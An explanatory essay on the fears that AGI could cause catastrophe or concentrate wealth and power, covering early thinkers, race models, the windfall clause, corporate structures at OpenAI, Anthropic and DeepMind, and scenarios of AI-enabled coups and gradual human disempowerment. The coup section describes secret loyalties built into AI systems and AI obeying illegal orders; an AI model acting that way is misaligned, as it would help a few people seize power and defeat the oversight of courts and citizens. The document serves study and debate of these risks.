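# The fear that AGI would be dangerous and concentrate wealth and power, and how it shaped AI companies

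## Where the concern came from, and the company forms it involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, and some companies have written their own into contracts. Several of the companies that set out to build AGI had founders who feared it. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and a group of former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. These founders thought that AGI built carelessly could be a catastrophe. They also thought that whoever controlled it could gain extreme wealth and power, and they worried about having that control themselves as well as about their rivals having it. Many of these companies' unusual legal arrangements come from these two worries.

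An accident could happen without anyone intending harm. Developers might train a system more capable than themselves, but get its goals slightly wrong or stop testing too early. By the time they noticed, they could no longer correct it.

Domination is possible only if the system works, doing what its developer asks better than any rival's system or workforce. The developer then uses it to win markets and perhaps, later, political or military contests. This is usually called power concentration, meaning that a small group gains economic, political or military control that others can no longer check, with extreme wealth at the mild end.

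A remedy for one of the two fears can make the other worse, though people often treat them as one. Better methods of controlling AI lower the risk of an accident, but they also give its owner a more reliable tool.

What joins the fears is a race. If the winner takes that much, coming second looks terrible, and testing takes time. A developer who would happily spend two more years on safety has a reason to skip them if a less careful rival might finish first. The bigger the prize, the stronger the temptation, so the possibility of domination raises the chance of an accident. (Researchers have put this into a formal model, but the basic logic needs no mathematics.)

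### The idea before the companies

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that people would need to keep the machine under control, but he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

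That mixture of alarm and impatience recurred over the next fifty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that giving such a system human values was a serious unsolved problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to it.

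Yudkowsky (2004) had already expressed both fears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. His main worry was carelessness. He argued that an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces, because that would satisfy the goal its programmers gave it. Any one "meddling dabbler" would probably fail to build a working system, but there were many dabblers and computing power kept getting cheaper. When asked about terrorists writing an AI, he said he worried more about "brilliant young well-intentioned" university researchers with venture capital, because they would probably build one sooner and the outcome would be the same.

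On domination, Yudkowsky held that the AI's programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He thought they should avoid hijacking humanity's future or giving people a motive to fight over what went into the machine. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and act where those wishes agree. He wanted to share control through the AI's goals. The later companies, which did not know how to write such a goal, tried to share some of that control through charters and boards.

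In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, described both dangers in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) should be given the goal of benefiting everyone. Its creators might instead choose to make it serve only themselves, or they might mean well but make a big mistake in designing its goals, and get a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. He thought the first superintelligence could well be unrivalled, because it would plan better than anyone else and could develop powerful new technologies. It might also arrive suddenly, going from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days rather than years. Yet he too recommended speed. He thought superintelligence would probably come anyway and could help with other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology,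 so the safest course was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took these arguments to a much larger audience, including people with the money to act on them. It also gave the second fear a name, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2015), in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, found several flaws in the analysis and objected above all to the idea that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build into an AI. If Davis is right, there is much less reason to fear accidents but just as much reason to fear domination, because a machine that can reliably follow ethical rules can presumably follow its owner's rules too.

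In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to discuss the technology's future with people from Bostrom's circle. The meeting led to an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk pledged $10 million for that research. Concern about AGI had previously been confined mostly to mailing lists and philosophy departments, but the letter's signers included people who built AI.

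Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and would co-found OpenAI that December, took up the subject on his blog a few weeks later. *Technology predictions* listed famous wrong predictions and ended with a current one, that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous". In a two-part post, "Machine intelligence", he called developing it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that the machine could wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could use the resources that people use. He recommended Bostrom's book, and thanked "especially" Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, for reading drafts.

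Altman proposed extensive regulation as a remedy. A new government agency would watch companies' progress and, past a certain point, might require developers to work on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review. He also wanted a rule that the first superhuman system should detect others under development and otherwise have no effect on the world. The rule would have stopped whoever built the system first from using their lead, though Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement it.

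A separate post of his from the same period, "The Software Revolution", named "the concentration of power in small groups" as a major challenge, alongside the loss of jobs. His examples were about the power to destroy rather than the dominance of AI companies. He thought a few hundred people with laptops might build an AI that could end human life, whereas the atomic bomb had taken the resources of a nation. He was badly wrong about the resources AI would need. The strongest systems turned out to require enormous data centres, and their cost did more than anything else to push OpenAI towards investors. He proposed keeping the good side's technology ahead of the bad side's, reasoning that if people could make a bad AI, maybe they could make a good one to stop it.

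### Where the two fears pull apart

If one careful developer is far ahead, it can test for years without being overtaken, which lowers the risk of an accident. But everything then depends on what that developer does with its lead. If everyone has the technology instead, no one can dominate, but everyone is free to be reckless.

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they would spread AI as widely as possible. Within days the blogger Scott Alexander objected, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), that they were worried about the wrong danger. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If they are evenly matched, Dr. Amoral wins because he skips the tests. The hope is that the best researchers all join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download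 them and switch on the AI without testing it. Alexander wrote that openness risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

Altman had already argued for openness in an interview that Alexander quotes. He reasoned that because most people are good, many AIs spread among many people would keep the occasional bad actor in check, while nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI if it went wrong or the wrong person controlled it.

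The disagreement depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. If progress is gradual and control is easy, there will be many roughly equal systems and the main worry is who owns them. *Should AI Be Open?* concedes that OpenAI's plan makes sense in that case. But if a system can go from cow-level intelligence to superhuman in a month, people will lose control of AI before everyone can get their own. Alexander thought the same reasoning addressed the most frightening kind of domination, in which a company uses AI to overpower a government. That could happen only if the AI improved too quickly for the government to react, and then giving the designs to everyone, including people who would misuse them, would be about the worst policy available.

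This is a good argument against publishing designs, but a weaker reason to relax about domination. Alexander expected governments to break up a company that grew too strong, and he expected software to spread because copying it costs almost nothing. But a company can sell access to its model while keeping the only copy on its own servers, and a government may prefer to use a dominant AI company rather than break it up.

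One way to take both fears seriously without giving the designs to Dr. Amoral is to leave the technology with a careful developer who has to answer to somebody. Setting up that accountability is a problem of company law.

### Whom the directors answer to

A board of directors runs a corporation and appoints its chief executive, so it matters who can choose the directors and who can sue them.

In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect the board, usually with one vote per share, and the directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. A holder of a single share can sue on the corporation's behalf, subject to some procedural hurdles. Judges seldom second-guess an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest, so a board has wide freedom to spend money on safety if it thinks the company will benefit in the long run. It has much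 less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, directors must in certain conditions sell to the highest bidder, as the law professor Jens Dammann explained in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. A careful AGI developer could therefore have to sell itself to a careless company that offers more.

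A nonprofit has no stockholders. It can make large profits, but it can't distribute them to owners. Its directors, who often choose their own successors, must serve its charitable purpose, and its assets must be used for that purpose. Discussing OpenAI, the law professor Michael Dorff told Engadget that a nonprofit's board can't give up valuable assets just because a new structure would be more convenient. The state attorney general can go to court to enforce the purpose. Donors and members of the public usually can't, though the exceptions differ by state. In principle this is the strongest protection against anyone getting rich from AGI, but it depends on a public official who has many other charities to watch. A nonprofit also can't raise money by selling shares, which is a severe handicap if it needs billions of dollars' worth of computing.

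The public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between these. It is a for-profit company whose stockholders elect the board and can receive the profits, but its certificate of incorporation must name a public benefit. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit.

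The duty is hard to enforce. The statute doesn't say how much weight each interest should get. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. They owe no duty to the people affected or to the beneficiaries of the stated purpose, so someone harmed by the company's AI can't sue over how the directors balanced the interests. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. For companies listed on a national exchange, the Delaware Code lowers the requirement to shares worth $2 million, if that is less than 2%.

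At a private PBC worth $100 billion, 2% is about $2 billion of stock, which few shareholders other than the founders and the biggest investors will have. Once the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough to sue. A listing therefore lets far more people enforce the balance, but they are all still investors, and they may well sue because the board has cared too little about profit.

The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit, but it needn't publish the report unless its own rules require that. So PBC status allows directors to be careful but does little to make them. It may also let them refuse to sell to a reckless buyer. Dammann was fairly confident that the Revlon doctrine doesn't apply to PBCs, but Dorff pointed out to Engadget that nobody had tested this in court. A nonprofit corporation without stock can't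 become a PBC by merging with one, because Delaware law forbids such mergers.

Stockholders choose the board of a PBC, so it matters which stockholders have the votes. A corporation can issue several classes of shares with different voting rights and financial claims. Technology founders have long used this to sell most of a company and keep control of it, typically by giving their own shares ten votes each. Share classes can also give votes to people with almost no money at stake, as they do at Anthropic. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers for the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that holders of its Class T shares can elect some of the directors, eventually a majority, but that the shares' financial claim is very small.

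Directors elected by the holder of a special class of stock owe the same duties as the rest of the board, and the same people can sue them. But the holder can replace them, which is quicker than a lawsuit and doesn't require persuading a judge. If the company ignored the holder's vote, the holder could sue to enforce the certificate of incorporation.

A person holding the Class T shares could die, sell them or change their mind, so Anthropic put them in a purpose trust. In most trusts, the trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. The trustees of a purpose trust serve an aim, which for Anthropic's trust is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so there is no beneficiary who can sue. Delaware law allows the trust agreement to say who may enforce it. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic's agreement gives that right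 to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. They mention no public official or outside group with the same right, though the trustees might one day have to limit the profits of the company and these stockholders.

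## How advanced AI could concentrate wealth and power

People who fear that AGI would concentrate wealth and power usually have in mind a developer whose research lead over everyone else keeps growing, a shift of income from workers to the owners of machines, a coup that needs very few accomplices, or a slow decline in how much the economy and the state need people. It isn't obvious how a software company could gain power that nobody can check, since governments still tax, fine and sue technology companies that have dominated markets. But each scenario depends on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

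### A research lead that compounds

A lead of a few months could grow into what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage." Suppose a company trains a system that does AI research as well as its own staff. The company can then run thousands of copies day and night, which might set off Good's intelligence explosion while a rival still depends on people. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI at all, expects runaway progress at about this point.

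Fast progress alone doesn't make a lead decisive. If two companies both double their systems' ability every year, and company A starts with twice the ability of company B, A still has only twice B's ability ten years later. A's advantage grows if better systems do faster research. Suppose a doubling takes a year at ability 1, six months at ability 2, three months at ability 4, and so on. If B starts at 1 and A at 2, then after ten and a half months A has reached 16 and B hasn't yet reached 2. In this model A's ability becomes infinite after a year. That can't happen, because chips, electricity and slow experiments would limit progress at some point. But A is only ever one year ahead, and B would make the same climb a year later unless A stopped it. Whether the lead is decisive therefore depends on what A can do in that year.

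This argument depends on several premises. AI has to do all of the research, not only the programming. Each gain has to speed up the next one more than the harder remaining problems slow it down. Rivals have to be unable to copy the leader. And the leader has to turn technical ability into money, weapons or political control before anyone stops it.

Copying could keep a leading AI developer from gaining a decisive advantage. Rivals can hire the leader's researchers, read what it publishes, steal its designs or train their own models on its model's answers. Some developers also release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy. If a rival can catch up in three months, and the leader needs a year to do anything drastic, nobody gets a decisive advantage. But the faster the leader progresses, the further behind a three-month delay leaves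 its rivals. The leader can also keep its best system for its own research, so that rivals can't train on its answers.

A company is also subject to a government that can arrest its executives or take over its data centres, and that would have good reason to do so long before the company could resist. Aguirre thinks the major powers will act if an adversary is developing something that could give it a decisive advantage. He also thinks governments may take over the giant AI companies, unless the companies gain effective control of the governments. State power therefore makes a company's bid for domination less likely to succeed, but the state that intervenes may end up with the same advantage, or start a war to stop someone else from getting it.

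### The race model

Fear of a rival's lead can do harm even if no lead would be decisive. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model to work out how much harm it can do.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, meaning its talent and resources, between 0 and a maximum µ (mu). Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but if µ is small, a team can win by skipping precautions.

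A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". Everyone gets 0 after a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Say there are n teams and all have chosen the same safety s, so that each wins with probability 1/n. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the team gains εes/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

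s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Cutting safety doesn't improve any team's odds of winning, because they all cut it by the same amount. Every team would be better off if they all chose complete safety, but each would then have a reason to cut it a little.

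Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
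| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity (e), so a leader who is 0.3 ahead at e = 1 has a safety level of only 0.3. But when both µ and e are low, the race can be safer with public capabilities than when each team knows only its own.

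Adding teams usually raises the risk as well. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and encouraging groups to merge. Merging lowers the risk of an accident but also leaves the technology in fewer hands, which the model does not count as a separate harm. The model includes what people would suffer under a victorious rival only through e, which reflects how bad the teams themselves think that would be. The worse a developer thinks life would be under a rival's AGI, the higher its e and the less careful it will be.

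This simple model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that safety always slows a team down, and that no regulator or customer rewards a careful team. Nobody knows what µ or e would be for real companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But the model shows that a race can end badly even if no team is reckless or stupid.

### Income moving from workers to owners

Wealth could concentrate even if no one gets a decisive lead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Most people get their spending money by working, which is a large part of why the economy makes what they want.

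In a hypothetical economy, 100 people have a total income of 100. Everyone works, and wages total 60, or 0.6 each. Ten of the people also own all the capital, which earns 40, or 4 for each owner. An owner's income is therefore 4.6, nearly eight times that of someone who only works. AI then takes over most of the work, output doubles to 200, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 20%. Wages now total 40, or 0.4 each, and capital earns 160, or 16 for each owner. The 90 people who only work are a third poorer than before, while each owner's income has risen to 16.4, which is 41 times a worker's.

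If output had more than tripled from 100, the workers would have gained too, since 20% of 300 is the 60 they started with. But they would still account for a much smaller share of spending, so they would have less influence on what the economy produces.

This would require machines to do nearly everything people do for pay, more cheaply, including any new jobs that appear. Earlier machines didn't do that. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate, and people whose tasks disappeared could move to others. Ownership of AI and chips would also have to stay concentrated, and governments would have to choose not to redistribute the resulting income. Rising wages in the early years wouldn't rule out this outcome. In a simplified scenario that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse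 before machines have taken over the last tasks.

Aguirre writes that AI companies are competing for a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion of annual output. To capture it, they have to charge much more than their costs. If several companies sell similarly good systems, or if a good open model is free, competition will push prices down and much of the gain will go to consumers. This is a strong objection to the idea that one AI company will become extremely rich. Competition protects workers less, because AI still needs scarce things such as chips, electricity and land, and money that used to be paid as wages can go to their owners.

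The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising and controlling AI. If they are right about the pace, labour's share of income may still collapse, but voters will have decades to tax the owners. Labour's share need not collapse if they are also right about supervision.

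Kulveit and colleagues think human oversight won't last, because companies that insist on close oversight will lose to companies that don't. They also expect people and firms to stop investing in a skill once they think a machine will soon have it, which would make the change happen sooner. The disagreement is largely about whether human oversight will remain worth paying for. It probably will for a long time where a mistake is expensive or the law requires a responsible person, but a lot of office work meets neither condition.

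### Promising the profits away in advance

A government could tax the owners, and an AI company could also promise to give away some of its future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that companies sign such a promise while enormous profits are still a remote prospect. The money would benefit humanity broadly, for instance by supporting people who have lost their jobs to automation.

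The amount works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit, but the slices depend on how large the profit is compared with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In an example by O'Keefe and colleagues, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). Their illustrative rates then work out as follows:

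| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10% of its profit and keeps about $4.5 trillion. At these rates, the clause would fund a lot of good but do little to limit the company's power.

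Signing early is cheap because the company will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of reaching such profits and would then owe the same sum every year. They put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year. They think the low expected cost also makes the clause legal for an ordinary American company, because courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. Companies take a similar gamble when they grant stock options, which may be worth little at the time but billions later. OpenAI applied a related idea to investors' returns in 2019, when it capped their profit.

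One objection is that elected governments should tax windfall profits and decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs the agreement of a few companies rather than a political majority, and it can send money across borders. A company that owed half a trillion dollars a year could afford lawyers to help it avoid paying, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would find loopholes or refuse to pay.

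*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a separate problem, whether a company would want to sign, by adding the clause to the race model. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company is disadvantaged by signing first. The winner then gives away a fixed share of its prize. Companies may not care for the causes that receive the money, so the model includes a "donation enmity", which runs from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

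Sharing the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so companies have less reason to skimp on safety. If the winner gives everything away, the gap disappears and everyone chooses complete safety. Each company's payoff is then 1 minus its donation enmity. Suppose two companies with e = 0.5 and µ = 2 will know each other's capabilities during the race. Without a clause, they face the 23% chance of disaster in the table above, and each company's average payoff is about 0.58. Promising to give away the entire prize is therefore better for them than racing without a clause if donation enmity is below about 0.4. This limit rises with more competitors or more enmity, so companies in the most dangerous races gain the most by signing.

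Bova and colleagues also asked whether companies would want to back out after learning who is ahead. They found that this knowledge often strengthens the case for a clause, and concluded that a promise made early would be credible. But under their equations, a leader so far ahead that it can be completely safe without losing its lead gains nothing from the clause and loses its donation. Even a leader that could keep its lead at 90% safety would rather cancel a promise to give everything away if its donation enmity were 0.3, because its payoff would be 0.7 with the promise and 0.9 without it. The clause therefore works best in a close race and worst when one company has a decisive lead. Everyone else would most want to bind that company, and by then it might be strong enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

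### A coup with few accomplices

Money buys influence, but anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to pass on orders, and workers have to keep the power and trains running, and any of them can refuse. Ordinary government also depends on cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues note that tax collection relies on most people paying without coercion, and that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

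Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered what happens when AI can do these people's jobs, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They identify three risk factors:

- A head of state or a chief executive might command a workforce of AI systems that are loyal to that person rather than to the law.
- Someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems, and an army or a ministry might then install them in the belief that they are neutral.
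- A few people might have sole access to AI with abilities that are useful in a coup, such as planning, hacking and designing weapons.

A coup of this kind requires AI that can do the work of institutions, including armed work, and institutions that have already handed much of that work over to AI. The systems must obey illegal orders, and the plotters' opponents must lack comparable systems. The coup could happen even if the AI had not gone wrong.

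Skeptics usually reply that governments have armies and AI companies don't. That is a good reason to think a chief executive couldn't openly take over a large country, though hidden loyalties in the army's own AI systems would weaken it. The argument doesn't apply to a president or prime minister who already has lawful command of the army and only needs it to obey.

Developers could train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, and outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties. Governments could also make sure that courts, legislatures and several companies have access to powerful AI, so that no small group has exclusive access. But the more widely a capability spreads, the more people can misuse it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of AI risks, Grey and Segerie (2025) warn that one motivated person with AI might manage what used to take a team of experts, with examples including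 biological weapons and cyberattacks. Giving a parliament access to a system carries much less of this risk than publishing the system's weights, which nobody can take back.

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept more of the risk that comes with wider access to AI. They argue that trying to keep AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure, and that society should strengthen its defences instead. How well that works depends on the threat. A software company can release a fix within days of finding a flaw, and defenders can use AI to look for flaws too. Making and distributing a vaccine against a new disease takes far longer, so the case for restricting access is stronger there.

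### Losing influence without anyone seizing it

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which, unlike in the scenarios above, people lose control and perhaps nobody gains it. Their argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments broadly serve people at present, for two reasons. First, people steer them on purpose by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, these systems can't run without people, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably educated and willing to take part.

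AI that replaces human work weakens people's influence over employers, markets and governments. Strikers have no leverage if the employer doesn't need them, and consumers without wages have little to spend. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. People can lose influence over culture in the same way. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living followers, and communities that adopted a sufficiently destructive one tended to die out or lose to others. That limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems create and pass on to each other.

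These changes also reinforce each other. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but the companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of that profit on lobbying and persuasion, and the policies they win make them richer. Nobody has to plan the whole process, since a manager who automates a department and a minister who buys an AI system to process claims can each be making a sensible decision.

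Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little influence over where the economy is going. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy appears wealthy. The researchers think this could end in human extinction, and that making individual AI systems do what their designers want wouldn't be enough to prevent it. Their argument weakens the case for relying on the right company to build AGI, because even a careful developer with an excellent board would still sell systems that replace workers.

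The argument depends on AI being cheaper or better than people at almost everything, competition punishing those who hold back, and the public failing to organise against it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the last of these. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include only feedbacks that make things worse, as if people would not resist. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who bargained for rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

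Jedlička expects conflict rather than a smooth decline. People whose living depends on AI companies could form one political bloc, and people who have lost out because of AI could form another. The fight could begin before the technology arrives, because people act on what they expect, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. He calls this kind of break in society a "social singularity". He doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union protects workers, the Communist Party controls China's economy and the United States regulates more lightly.

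This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the story goes, but it doesn't show that people would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI might change that. A country that protects its workers may also fall behind one that doesn't, which is why Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out eventually. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people still do most of the work.

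Early choices can last a long time, though. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauges, which Parliament set for Great Britain in 1846 after companies had built incompatible lines. Rules that workers win while they can still strike might likewise survive after strikes stop being effective, unless a government that no longer needs those workers repeals them.

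## DeepMind's attempts to stay independent of Google

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist who used to design video games, gave a talk about building AGI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to the journalist Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that Hassabis raised, and DeepMind officially started that November.

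Thiel had said a year earlier that his biggest fear was that the technology would take too long to arrive. Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder whom Hassabis had met at University College London, had the opposite worry. He told the forum LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. The third founder was Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since school. In *Supremacy* (2024), a history of DeepMind and OpenAI, the journalist Parmy Olson writes that Hassabis and Altman both began by thinking that companies like Google shouldn't fully control AI, because they put profit ahead of human welfare.

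In January 2014 Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google.

### Why the founders sold

Hodson gives the price Google paid for DeepMind as $600 million, while *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2025), a summary of Olson's book, gives it as $650 million. Facebook had offered more, so the founders weren't simply taking the highest offer.

Accounts differ on why they sold. Hodson thinks Hassabis didn't need to, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Olson stresses computing power, which DeepMind needed in huge amounts and Google had. In Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, as retold in the LessWrong post *Book review*, Hassabis was unenthusiastic about Google but disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. The reviewer thinks Hassabis resigned himself to giving up a lot of control so that he could be a scientist.

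The games plan would probably not have lasted, though Hodson may be right about DeepMind's bank balance in 2013. By Hodson's own figures, DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 alone, about 140 times what Hassabis had raised at the start. Hassabis's previous games studio had closed in 2005 after several flops.

### What Google promised

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating to get Google's money and computers without losing control of DeepMind. It would operate as a separate entity, and he insisted that it stay in London. The summary of *Supremacy* lists two further conditions: nobody would use DeepMind's work for military purposes, and an ethics board would oversee its AI.

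A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave the ethics board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind ever created, so that Google couldn't take it on its own. Another source said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the companies never published the members' names.

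As described, the agreement was much stronger than an advisory panel, but it covered only AGI. Google could use everything DeepMind made before AGI, and someone would have to decide whether a system counted as AGI. The secrecy also meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether Google was keeping its word, and they weren't reassured. In a 2015 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman wrote that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop AI first.

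It is still unclear exactly what became of the board. Hodson's source was confident in 2019 that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. According to the summary of Olson's account, Google agreed to an ethics board and soon abandoned the idea. Both could be true, because a contract can remain in force while the panel it sets up does nothing. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article from The Verge, noted that by 2021 the board's status was unclear even to reporters who followed the company.

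In 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, which was developing an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work needed hospital records, so he appointed a panel of independent reviewers and wrote that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Google took over the division in November 2018, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that Google couldn't use the data for its other products just because it now ran the app. That may have satisfied the wording of the promise, but patients had reason to think they were dealing with a separate company, and the reviewers couldn't keep it separate. One of them, Mike Bracken, had already quit in 2017. According to people familiar with his departure, he thought the panel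 was more for show than for oversight, and Suleyman had scoffed when he asked for the powers of a non-executive director.

### The proposals for autonomy

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a firmer guarantee of independence. In 2015 Google reorganised itself as a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet, and one idea was to make DeepMind a separate company within the group. DeepMind would then have answered to Alphabet's chief executive, the Google co-founder Larry Page, instead of to Sundar Pichai, who ran Google. Page was sympathetic, and Hodson described him in 2019 as the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. But Alphabet would still have owned all the shares, so the arrangement would have kept DeepMind further from Google's products without limiting what its owner could do. It also depended on who ran Alphabet, and in December 2019 Page stepped down and Pichai took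 over Alphabet as well as Google.

*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out among the proposals. Others would then have owned part of DeepMind, but Alphabet would still have chosen the directors as long as it kept most of the votes.

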